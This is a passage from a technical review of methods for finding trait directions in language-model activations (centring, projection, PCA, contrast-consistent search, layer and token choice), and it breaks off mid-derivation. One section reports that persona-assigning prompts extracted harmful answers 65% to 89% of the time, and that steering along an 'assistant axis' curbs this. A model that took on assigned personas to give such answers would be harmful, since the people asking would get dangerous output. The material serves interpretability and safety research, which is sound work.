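If every direction contains the same $g$, subtracting the average direction removes it, even when $g$ is unknown. But directions may contain different amounts of it, for instance because some training runs had a stronger effect than others. Suppose the average over many traits contains a shared component of length 3, and two unrelated traits contain 2 and 4, each with its own part of length 1. Subtracting the average leaves them with −1 and +1 along the shared axis, so their cosine is −0.5 and they look opposed only because one run changed its model more.

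Projection avoids this by removing however much each direction contains. With $\hat{g}$ as the average direction scaled to length one,

$$w'_i = w_i - (\hat{g} \cdot w_i)\,\hat{g}$$

Studies of emotion directions now often combine subtraction with a projection based on neutral text. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, follows a procedure that Sofroniew and colleagues had developed for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

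1. Average the activations of Gemma 2 27B over 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, leaving out the first tokens of each story.
2. Subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
3. Run PCA on activations from 500 emotionally neutral dialogues and keep the leading components that together explain half of the variance.
4. Project those components out of every emotion direction.

The last step removed 18% of the variance. The idea is that whatever varies a lot in neutral text, such as topic or format, probably isn't emotion.

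The benefit of the neutral-text projection is less clear. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) reports that, after this step, the correct emotion ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average on new stories, against 12th by chance. This shows that the final directions work, but not whether the projection improved them, because the comparison is only with chance. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) compared directions with and without the projection, using eight emotions in two small Qwen models. The projection improved emotion detection, but it didn't consistently improve the prediction of whether a text was positive or negative. They warn that it may discard relevant information along with the noise.

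A matched fine-tune addresses the cause more directly. The researcher trains a second model on data of the same kind, format and size but without the trait, and subtracts its average activation instead of the original model's:

$$(m + g + u_i) - (m + g) = u_i$$

Hunter and colleagues trained such controls on data meant to elicit "nothing in particular", but used them only to measure behaviour. The controls reproduced only part of the general effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average trait run lowered care for the user by 0.99 on their standardised scale, and the control runs lowered it by 0.34. Claims of sentience rose by 0.72 and 0.15 respectively. Some of the general effect must therefore come from training on any pronounced trait, and a bland control would not remove that part. A control trained on the opposite pole of the same trait, like the contrast Geng and colleagues used for prompts, should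 remove more.

### What the removal costs

Subtracting the mean creates opposition where there was none. Take $k$ unrelated directions, all of length one and perpendicular to each other. After centring, each pair has a dot product of $-1/k$ and each direction has a squared length of $1 - 1/k$, so

$$\cos(\tilde{w}_i, \tilde{w}_j) = \frac{-1/k}{1 - 1/k} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

Centring trait directions on their common mean makes them sum to zero. If the n centred directions are equally long, the average cosine between pairs is therefore −1/(n − 1), even when the traits are related. This is a negligible −0.006 for 171 emotions, but −0.04 for 24 traits and −0.14 for eight. For two traits it is always exactly −1, so centring two slightly different flattery directions makes them exact opposites.

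*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) centres the directions for only six emotions, which forces the average cosine between them to about −0.2. In such a set, a cosine of −0.2 between happiness and sadness would not be evidence that they are opposed. Projecting out neutral components afterwards doesn't fix this, because directions that sum to zero still sum to zero after a projection.

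Comparing each trait with the average of the *other* traits doesn't help either. Khan and colleagues define their emotion directions this way, and they point out that the eight directions sum to zero. In fact this comparison is just centring with a different scale:

$$\bar{h}_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \bar{h}_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(\bar{h}_i - \bar{h}\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average over all $k$ traits. Projecting out the average direction, as Hunter and colleagues did, also leaves remainders that sum to zero. The bias is small with 24 traits, and it affects the random pairs in their permutation test as much as it affects the supposed opposites, so it can't explain their null result.

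Centring also makes each trait's direction depend on the other traits in the set. If a set contains flattery and nine traits that share a hostile component, the mean contains 90% of that component. The centred flattery direction then points away from hostility, and a logit lens may list friendly words that have nothing to do with flattery itself. Using a baseline from outside the set, such as neutral text or a matched fine-tune, avoids both problems.

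Projecting out the shared axis, however, deletes any trait that lies along it. Suppose the shared component has length 3 and one trait adds 1 in the same direction. Subtracting the mean leaves about 1, but projection leaves nothing. A disposition to neglect the user could be such a trait in Qwen3.5-9B, since fine-tuning on other traits already pushed the model's behaviour that way. We can't distinguish a trait along the shared axis from a stronger general effect of training by looking at the directions alone, because both add length in the same direction. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as a neutral fine-tune with a similarly strong general effect.

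Subtracting a matched control can introduce a shared component. Every training run has quirks, so subtracting the same control from every trait adds that control's quirks, with the sign reversed, to every trait direction. If the control's quirk vector has the same norm as each trait's own component, the directions for two unrelated traits have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Averaging three such controls with independent quirks reduces this to 0.25.

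*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that fully removing the shared parts of personality directions impaired the model's response to steering, so it separated only pairs of traits with a cosine above 0.5. Jorgensen and colleagues had better results removing only the general offset (centring). At one layer of GPT-J-6B, an older open model, centring raised average accuracy on six word tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, though it didn't improve accuracy at every layer.

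### The assistant axis

Sometimes the shared component is the most informative one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role, subtracted the mean over roles and ran PCA. In all three models, the leading component had roles like "evaluator" and "consultant" at one end and roles like "bard" and "ghost" at the other. The model's default assistant persona was almost at the edge of this component and nearer the middle of the other components they checked.

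They define the assistant axis as a difference in means, the default assistant's average activation $a$ minus the average $\bar{r}$ over fully played roles. It had a cosine above 0.71 with the leading component at the middle layer. Any role $r_i$ measured against the default assistant therefore contains the axis with a minus sign:

$$r_i - a = -(a - \bar{r}) + (r_i - \bar{r})$$

Subtracting the mean over roles removes the component that all the roles share. The roles still differ in how far they are from the assistant, so the axis from the assistant to the roles can reappear as the leading principal component.

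This shared component has a causal effect on behaviour. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to drop their identity as an AI, and large steps often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant end made them resist prompts that assign a persona to obtain harmful answers. Without this steering, those prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time.

Lu and colleagues also tested a gentler intervention that acts only when the activation falls below a threshold $\tau$ on the axis $v$:

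$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 5 and an activation scores 2, the formula adds $3v$ to raise the score to 5. It leaves an activation that scores 6 unchanged. Applying the formula at several layers reduced harmful responses, as scored by a judge model, by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability benchmarks. The test used Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which were not frontier models.

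A researcher who removed the assistant axis as a nuisance would lose this information, but the axis isn't enough on its own. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers. Distance along the axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual persona, and the rest of the direction is needed to tell which character it has taken on. It therefore makes sense to record the two parts separately.

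A trait direction can also include a component along the axis when none of the examples involve role-play. Conversations about a user's emotional problems or the model's own nature moved all three models away from the assistant end, while coding conversations did not. If most of the flattering examples in a dataset come from emotional conversations and most of the non-flattering ones come from coding, their difference in means will partly measure this drift.

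Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, report another shared direction with a clear function. They trained a linear probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers as the default assistant, then applied it to the same model under other personas. An "evil" persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's ($r$ = −0.15), but the assistant's probe still predicted them with a positive correlation ($r$ = 0.24). The researchers also steered the model's choices between two tasks by adding the direction to one task and subtracting it from the other. Averaged over six personas, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 5% at the most negative steering strength to 95% at the most positive. The direction seems to represent how much the current persona favours a task, even though different personas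 favour different tasks. Projecting it out because the personas share it would remove what drives their choices.

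## Why does PCA often find something other than the trait?

PCA doesn't use labels, so its first component follows the trait only if the trait varies more than everything else. PCA recovered the assistant axis from data in which Lu and colleagues had varied the role and kept the questions fixed, so the role was the main difference between activations. Ordinary conversations also differ in topic, length and format, and activations vary with their position in the text.

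A trait's variance depends on how far it moves the activations and on how common it is. If a fraction $p$ of the examples show the trait, and it moves them by $s$, it adds a variance of

$$p(1-p)\,s^2$$

along its direction. For $s = 3$, that is 2.25 if half of the replies are flattering, but only 0.43 if 5% are. Suppose the topic adds a variance of 4 along a perpendicular direction. The leading component then follows the topic in both cases, whereas a difference in means still finds the trait if both groups cover the same topics.

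In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), a plot of the first two principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations showed true and false statements about cities as almost linearly separable by layer 14. For open-domain claims, the two groups overlapped at every layer. The city statements all follow a template, so they differ in little besides the names and whether they are true. Open-domain claims differ in many other ways, and the plot shows only two components, so the overlap is no evidence that the model fails to represent whether those claims are true.

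### How strong the trait has to be

PCA can miss a trait even when nothing competes with it except noise. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in each of $d$ coordinates, and $n$ examples in total split evenly between two groups whose averages are $s$ apart. The trait then adds a variance of $s^2/4$, and the leading component carries information about it only if

$$\frac{s^2}{4} > \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

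*Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) gives a version of this condition for any number of groups. With 4,096 coordinates and $s = 3$, the condition requires $n > 4096/2.25^2$, or about 810 examples.

The threshold exists because PCA picks the direction with the most variance in the sample, and among thousands of dimensions, some direction will have high sample variance by chance. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, pure noise with a true variance of 1 in every direction yields a leading component with a sample variance of about $(1 + \sqrt{4096/200})^2 \approx 31$, well above the true variance of 3.25 along the trait.

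Above the threshold, the leading component turns towards the trait gradually. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the formula for the overlap. With $\gamma = d/n$ and $\theta = s^2/4$, it is

$$\cos^2 \to \frac{1 - \gamma/\theta^2}{1 + \gamma/\theta}$$

For the same trait, this gives:

| Examples in total | Cosine with the trait, PCA | Cosine with the trait, difference in means |
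|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 0 | 0.31 |
| 800 | about 0 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Labels help most when data are scarce. With 200 examples, the difference in means is noisy but still points partly towards the trait, while PCA returns a direction unrelated to it.

*Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) explains that, below the threshold, the size of the leading component also can't be used to tell whether a signal is present. A better unlabelled method may not help. *Sparse PCA* (2024) considers a closely related model, in which the signal varies continuously instead of forming two groups. In that model, no method can estimate the signal's direction below the threshold if the direction could be anything. Other methods can succeed if the signal is confined to a few coordinates, but the residual stream has no built-in basis, so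 there is little reason to expect a trait to be confined in this way.

These results assume Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, and they are exact only in the limit of many dimensions and many examples. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that at any fixed size, the probability of losing the signal rises gradually, without a sharp cut-off. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which leaves fewer directions for noise to accumulate in, but the strongest of them may have far more variance than the trait. The figure of 810 is therefore an illustration, not a recommended sample size.

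### Pairs and the centring trap

Contrast pairs remove much of the competing variance, because subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the question adds to both. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues report that PCA on these differences can work better when the texts in each pair are similar apart from the target concept.

However, the usual first step of PCA can delete the trait. Write the difference for pair $i$ as

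$$d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^- = \delta + e_i$$

where $\delta$ is the average effect of the trait and $e_i$ is everything else. If the researcher always subtracts the plain reply from the flattering one, the average of the differences is $\delta$. PCA starts by subtracting the average, which most software does automatically, so only the $e_i$ remain.

For example, four pairs might have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Flattery adds 3 to the first coordinate every time, and something unrelated changes the second. Centring subtracts the average, (3, 0), which leaves the first coordinate at zero in all four pairs, so PCA returns the second coordinate as the leading component.

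Reversing the sign of half the differences avoids this. With the last two reversed, the set becomes (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 1). Its average is zero, its variance is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and PCA returns the trait. Zou and colleagues do this for behaviours, which they call functions, by multiplying every second difference by −1. Random signs have the same effect in a large sample:

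$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pm d_i) = \delta\delta^\top + \mathrm{Cov}(e_i)$$

Even with the sign changes, PCA's first component follows the trait only if the trait contributes more variance than any other difference within pairs. If the second coordinate had moved by 4 instead of 1, PCA would have returned it with or without the sign changes. A researcher who knows which reply is flattering can average the original differences to get $\delta$ directly. PCA is then mainly useful for its further components, which can help if the trait takes several directions.

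### Contrast-consistent search

Labels aren't always available. For example, a researcher may want to know which statements a model represents as true, but human labels record only what people believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this purpose in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Each question becomes a pair of texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". The method subtracts the average activation of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself. This centring preserves the truth signal as long as "Yes" is right for about half of the questions, because the signal then has opposite signs in different pairs and mostly cancels out in the averages.

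CCS then trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise, on average over the pairs,

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small if the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second term prevents the probe from achieving this by assigning 0.5 to every statement. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would have this consistency.

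Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by predicting any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could ignore the truth and output $p(x^+) = 1$ and $p(x^-) = 0$ if the question mentions a river, and 0 and 1 if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. They also proved that any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss but predicts an arbitrary feature, so the loss can't distinguish truth from other features.

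The theorems don't establish that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training would find it. A small calculation shows which features are a threat. Let $\ell$ be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", let $f = \pm 1$ be some feature of the question, and suppose

$$h = a\,\ell + b f + c\,\ell f, \qquad h^+ - h^- = 2a + 2cf$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are vectors. Centring removes $2a$. The part of the feature that is the same for both answers, $bf$, has already cancelled, so only $c$ remains. Mentioning a river matters only if it changes how the model processes the answer word. Truth does this by definition, because whether "Yes" is correct depends on the question. But so does whether "Yes" agrees with an opinion stated earlier in the prompt.

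Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS, PCA on the differences and k-means clustering on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They made a pair of texts from each review, one ending with a claim that the review was positive and the other with a claim that it was negative. All three methods recovered the review's sentiment well. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both texts in each pair. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means now separated the reviews by the added word. So did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, and some of them did so with 100% accuracy.

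Sentiment was still present in the activations. A logistic regression trained with labels recovered it, but this is weak evidence because its accuracy was measured on the training data. A plot of the first three principal components is more convincing because it also shows the reviews grouped by sentiment, though less prominently than by the added word.

A more realistic variant randomly inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative." The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. A researcher looking for truth would have found agreement with a character in the prompt or, as Farquhar and colleagues note, just whether two words in the prompt matched. However, an instruction-tuned model showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. There was also an exception in the banana test: on a topic-classification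 dataset, PCA on Chinchilla still found the correct answers because they were the more prominent feature.

### Replies and later tests

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why CCS behaves so much like PCA. On statements about cities in Llama-2-7B, CCS was 99% accurate when trained with its full loss, 98% with only the second term, and 70% with only the consistency term. The second term, which accounts for most of the accuracy, pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, as PCA does.

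They also propose a correction. PCA on the differences looks for the direction $w$ that maximises

$$\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot h^+) + \mathrm{Var}(w \cdot h^-) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(w \cdot h^+,\, w \cdot h^-)$$

The first two terms are large for any direction in which activations vary a lot, even if that variation has nothing to do with the contrast. Schouten and Bloem keep only the last term, which is large when the two members of a pair have opposite scores. Variation that is independent between the members contributes nothing to it. These are the accuracies for activations at the full stop after the answer:

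| Dataset | First component | Best of components 2–5 | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 51% | 97% (second) | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |
| Comparisons | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 93% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 53% (fifth) | 89% |

In three of these four datasets, anyone who checked only the first component could have concluded that the model didn't represent the answer, although a later component separated right from wrong almost perfectly. Finding that component requires labels, but the correction finds a good direction without them.

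The corrected method doesn't solve the problem that Farquhar and colleagues identified, since another feature can be just as contrastive as truth. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, the method's first direction predicted the correct answer at close to chance. Judging by the examples with the most extreme scores, it seemed to track whether the proposed answer was pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Schouten and Bloem recommend comparing the sizes of the leading eigenvalues, which measure how contrastive each direction is. If one is clearly larger than the rest, that suggests the pairs isolate a single feature, but it doesn't show which feature.

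The problem persists in newer models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two at random. Most methods, including some that use prompts instead of activations, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. The researchers think the difference reflects how salient each feature is to the model. Cluster-Norm, a 2024 method that normalises groups of similar pairs separately to suppress such features, did not appreciably improve accuracy.

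Canavan and colleagues also tested how centring affects unbalanced training sets. If "Yes" is right in a fraction $p$ of the pairs, centring leaves $4p(1-p)$ of the variance that truth would have in a balanced set, which is only about 4% at $p = 0.99$. As this predicts, CCS and PCA did much worse when all of the training solutions were correct than on a balanced set. When all of them were incorrect, both methods did about as well as on a balanced set or better, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps some wrong solutions are more convincing to the model than others, so the signal varies in strength and partly survives centring.

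In a test closer to auditing, methods had to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only a probe trained on a separate, labelled set of simple number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter version. A rare trait is therefore hard to find without labels, even when the model represents it.

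Methods that require more consistency have a similar limit. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) searched for labels that are consistent and mutually predictable according to a model. They then tested an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model given no information about this preference identified the preferred poems no better than chance. They had deliberately chosen a preference that nothing in the task made salient.

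### When PCA helps

PCA works well on data in which the trait is the main difference. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three models 600 statements for each of 14 personas, such as an extravert or a political conservative. Some statements matched the persona and others didn't. The two kinds separated along the principal components, most clearly in the last layers. This shows that the models represent a persona in text, but not that they have its traits. The same limit applies to the experiment in which Vennemeyer and colleagues inserted praise into replies.

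Mahadik and Skapars applied PCA to personas that the model itself played. For sycophancy, they used five sycophantic personas and five critical ones, each with two versions of its instructions and the same 12 questions. They averaged the activations over each persona's 24 replies, subtracted the mean over personas and ran PCA. The first component separated the sycophantic personas from the critical ones, and a similar set for deception gave a similar result. The three coordinates that helped their probes transfer between datasets were the first three components of this PCA.

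Averaging by persona makes the trait much easier to find. In the idealised noise model with 4,096 coordinates, PCA on 240 separate replies would need a separation of about 4.1 between the groups. Averaging each persona's 24 replies divides the noise variance by 24, so PCA on the ten averages would need a separation of only about 1.8. The large-sample formula is only a rough guide with ten averages, and averaging doesn't remove the quirks of individual personas. Still, the comparison shows that knowing which replies belong together can partly replace labels.

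This success is compatible with the failures that Farquhar and colleagues found. The words and opinions they added made something other than truth the most prominent feature, and PCA found that instead. Mahadik and Skapars chose personas that differed mainly in sycophancy, so the most prominent feature was the one they wanted. PCA used no labels, but the choice of personas provided much of the information that labels would have.

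Their probes also learned from labelled examples how to weight three components, rather than relying on the first alone, so it didn't matter much which of the three contained the trait. A probe restricted to three coordinates is also far less able to fit noise. Suppose the trait separates two groups by 3 and the three components preserve only half of that, 1.5. With 100 examples per group, a difference in means classifies about 77% of new examples correctly using the three coordinates, compared with 68% using all 4,096. With 10,000 per group, accuracy reaches 92% using the full activations but stays at 77% using the three coordinates, because they exclude the rest of the signal.

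When probes are transferred between datasets, the reduction can also remove confounds, which would explain why the gains were largest where raw probes transferred poorly. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic personas in one PCA improved many transfers between the two behaviours. But adding more personas didn't steadily improve the results, so the components still depend on which personas the researcher picks.

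## How do layer, token position and normalisation change the result?

These methods use activations the researcher chose to record, usually from one layer and either one token position or an average over many. The trait may be easy to read in the activations the researcher left out. Scale also affects the result, because activations differ in size between layers, tokens and coordinates, and the logit lens rescales its input vector.

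### The best layer depends on the task

A probe can separate examples as long as the trait is present in the activations at that layer. Steering also requires later layers to turn the added vector into behaviour. The logit lens shows the trait only if it lies along the final layer's token directions. These conditions can hold at different layers.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, measured all three for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, sound and images. It has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. A linear probe for the emotion of the input was most accurate at layer 27. Steering changed the emotion of the model's own text most at layer 20. The logit lens typically ranked the emotion word around 10,000th until layer 23, where it jumped to the top of the list. Two other models also had different best layers for probing and steering:

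| Model | Layers | Best for the probe | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't choose a steering layer by probe accuracy. This is sensible advice, but the gap between the best layers for probing and steering matters less than it appears to in the table. In the Qwen model, the probe reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, so that layer was good for both purposes. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later layers can act on a vector added there. In MiniCPM, steering four layers at once had no detectable effect on joy, so the position of its best steering layer means little.

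Their headline 26-fold difference in steering effect compares steering four middle layers of the Qwen model with steering layer 27 alone. Steering a single layer raised the probability of joy by 0.152 at layer 18 and by 0.021 at layer 27, about a sevenfold difference. The confidence intervals for both effects include zero, so even that ratio is very uncertain.

The gap between the best layers for probing and steering doesn't appear in every model either. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes. In one model, probing worked best at layer 8 and steering at layers 5 to 7. Another model had no gap, and steering was strongest at layers 8 to 10.

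Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that the logit lens can be a good guide to which layer to steer. For prompts with a one-token answer, Billa computed the difference in mean activations between prompts with one answer, such as "Spanish", and prompts with other answers. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the lens's accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering towards the chosen answer worked in these late layers but not in the middle layers. Across 24 simple concepts, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, depending on the model.

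Nadaf's vectors for country capitals steered best in early layers where the lens detected nothing. This seems to conflict with Billa's result because the two kinds of vector have different effects. Billa's vector promotes one answer, so it works where it already points towards that answer's token. Nadaf's vectors start an operation that later layers must carry out. If a flattery direction works like Nadaf's vectors, an empty lens readout isn't a reason to avoid a layer.

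Billa also reports that a trained probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, although steering in early layers had no effect. That accuracy may be weaker evidence than it sounds if the probe was trained to distinguish the groups used for steering. Those groups were so unequal that always guessing the larger one would have been right 88% to 99% of the time.

Steering at a single layer may also be too little to change behaviour. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes steering with probe weights at a layer where probes performed close to their best. This produced a visible shift at that layer, but the shift disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering over a range of layers produced a shift that lasted to the output.

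### Where studies locate personas

Cintas and colleagues ran PCA on activations from the last token of statements that either match a persona or don't. The two groups were far apart only in the final third of the 32 layers.

Part of the increase they observed comes from the size of the activations. For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, the distance between the two groups grew from 0.403 at layer 1 to 27.57 at layer 31, a factor of 68. The Calinski–Harabasz score, which they also report, compares the squared distance between groups with the squared spread within them, so it doesn't depend on scale. It rose from 340.6 to 3,264.5. The distance relative to the spread therefore grew by

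$$\sqrt{\frac{3264.5}{340.6}} \approx 3.1$$

The last layer separated the groups only about three times better. The remaining factor of about 22 reflects a general increase in scale. The silhouette score measures overlap independently of scale, and a score of 1 would mean perfectly compact and separate groups. It was already 0.50 at layer 1 and reached 0.79 at layer 31. The early separation probably comes from the wording of the statements.

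In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied where a persona first takes shape when a system prompt tells the model to adopt it. They computed the difference in means at every layer and compared its direction between layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction changed sharply at the attention step of layer 20 and then stayed stable to the end of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at layer 14. A direction computed before the change may therefore be useless after it, even for the same persona.

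The researchers traced the change to three attention heads in each model. Heads are the parallel units that make up an attention step, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream. The researchers calculated the dot product of each head's contribution to the persona direction with the direction of the whole attention step. The same three heads scored highest for all six personas, including sycophancy. Switching off the high-scoring heads in layer 20 and two other layers of the Qwen model sharply reduced the persona, while switching off random heads did not.

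This evidence comes from instructing these models to play a persona, and a persona that comes from training may work differently. The location was also less clear in two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B, where several layers contained such heads.

### How the persona-vectors method chooses

A much-used procedure for trait directions comes from *Persona Vectors* by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025). As Izawa and colleagues and Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe it, the procedure is:

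1. Write five pairs of system prompts, one prompt in each pair to induce the trait and one to suppress it.
2. Combine them with 20 questions, which gives 200 prompts, and let the model reply.
3. Keep the replies that a judge model rates as coherent and as showing the intended behaviour.
4. Average the residual stream over all tokens of each reply, and take the difference in means at each layer.
5. Steer with the result at every fourth layer and choose the layer with the strongest effect.

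For Qwen2.5-7B, this search selected layer 20 for most traits and layer 16 for hallucination. For Llama-3.1-8B, it selected layer 16. Those choices fit the locations Izawa and colleagues found, since 16 is the first multiple of four after layer 14. But the search optimises steering, so these may not be the best layers for detecting a trait.

Later studies often reuse layers from earlier work without repeating the search. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used layer 16 or 20 for OLMo-3-7B because of the earlier results. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer at about half the model's depth for every trait. This saves work and avoids choosing a layer that scored best only by chance, but a readout's failure at a layer chosen this way is weak evidence about the rest of the model.

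### One token or an average

*Persona Matters* computes three versions of each vector, using activations from the last prompt token, averaged over the prompt, or averaged over the response. Its experiments use the response average. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the activation at the last prompt token can't depend on the wording of the reply. If that activation differs between a flattering model and the original on the same prompt, the difference arose before the model wrote any flattery. A response average also includes activations affected by compliments the model has already written, so it may detect praise in the text rather than a disposition to praise.

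Averages also dilute traits that show on only a few tokens. Suppose flattery adds 3 along some direction on 5 of a reply's 100 tokens. The average moves by only

$$\frac{5}{100} \cdot 3 = 0.15$$

which is a twentyfold reduction. How much this harms detection depends on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on each token and is independent between tokens, averaging shrinks it to 0.1, and a midpoint threshold still classifies 77% of replies correctly. If all tokens share the same noise, for instance because it comes from the topic, averaging doesn't reduce it and accuracy falls to 53%. Reading a single flattering token would give 93% in both cases, but the researcher would have to know where it is. For a trait that adds 3 on every token, on the other hand, the average is at least as good as any one token.

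*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) analyses this dilution mathematically and proposes giving more weight to tokens that carry the signal. A simpler option is to score every token and keep the highest score. In the example with independent noise, this would classify about 94% of replies correctly. It would do worse on long replies, because noise is more likely to produce a high score when there are more tokens.

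Each token has to be scored before the maximum is taken. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate over the tokens instead produces a vector that mixes coordinates from different tokens and may not resemble any activation in the reply. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the two orders for detecting hallucinations. Taking the maximum of raw activations did worse than averaging in 9 of 12 settings, but taking it after a small network had extracted features from each token did better in all 12.

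Experiments disagree about which token position works best, as expected if traits differ in how many tokens they affect. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) finds that the last token works best for recognising environmental content in sentences, but the maximum over tokens works best for social and governance content. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the last token was significantly better than an average or a maximum over tokens in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. However, these comparisons favour the last token because none of the alternatives fitted a direction to all token positions.

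For steering, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that averaging over tokens produced better language vectors than using the last token. This makes sense, because almost every token of a French text is evidence that it is French. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares vectors for personal values computed from the whole response with vectors computed from only its first, middle or last five tokens. The five-token vectors steered less well and sometimes pushed the model in the wrong direction. The paper presents this as evidence that information about values is spread over the response. But an average over five tokens is also noisier than one over the whole response, which could also explain the result.

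Even neighbouring tokens can give very different directions. Chat prompts end with a few fixed formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares these tokens as sources of steering vectors. Vectors for moods succeeded about 73% of the time when taken from the token that opens the assistant's header, and 99% of the time when taken from the token that closes it, two tokens later. "The last token of the prompt" is therefore too vague to describe a method, since it could mean the user's last word or any of these formatting tokens.

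### Normalising a difference is not the same as adding it

The final normalisation in the logit lens expects an activation, and a difference in means is usually much shorter. In most recent open models, including the Llama and Qwen families, the normalisation is

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\; g \odot \frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $g$ contains one learned gain for each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Whatever the length of $h$, the vector has length $\sqrt{d}$ before the gains. Applied to a difference $\delta$ on its own, the lens gives

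$$\mathrm{lens}(\delta) = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|\delta\|}\, W_U\,(g \odot \delta)$$

A researcher usually wants to know something else, namely how the logits change when $\delta$ is added to an activation $h$. Let $\hat{h} = h/\|h\|$. Adding a small $\delta$ changes the length of the activation by about $\hat{h} \cdot \delta$, so

$$\frac{h + \delta}{\|h + \delta\|} \approx \frac{h + \delta}{\|h\|}\left(1 - \frac{\hat{h} \cdot \delta}{\|h\|}\right) \approx \hat{h} + \frac{\delta - (\hat{h} \cdot \delta)\,\hat{h}}{\|h\|}$$

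Multiplying by the gains and the unembedding gives the change in the logits:

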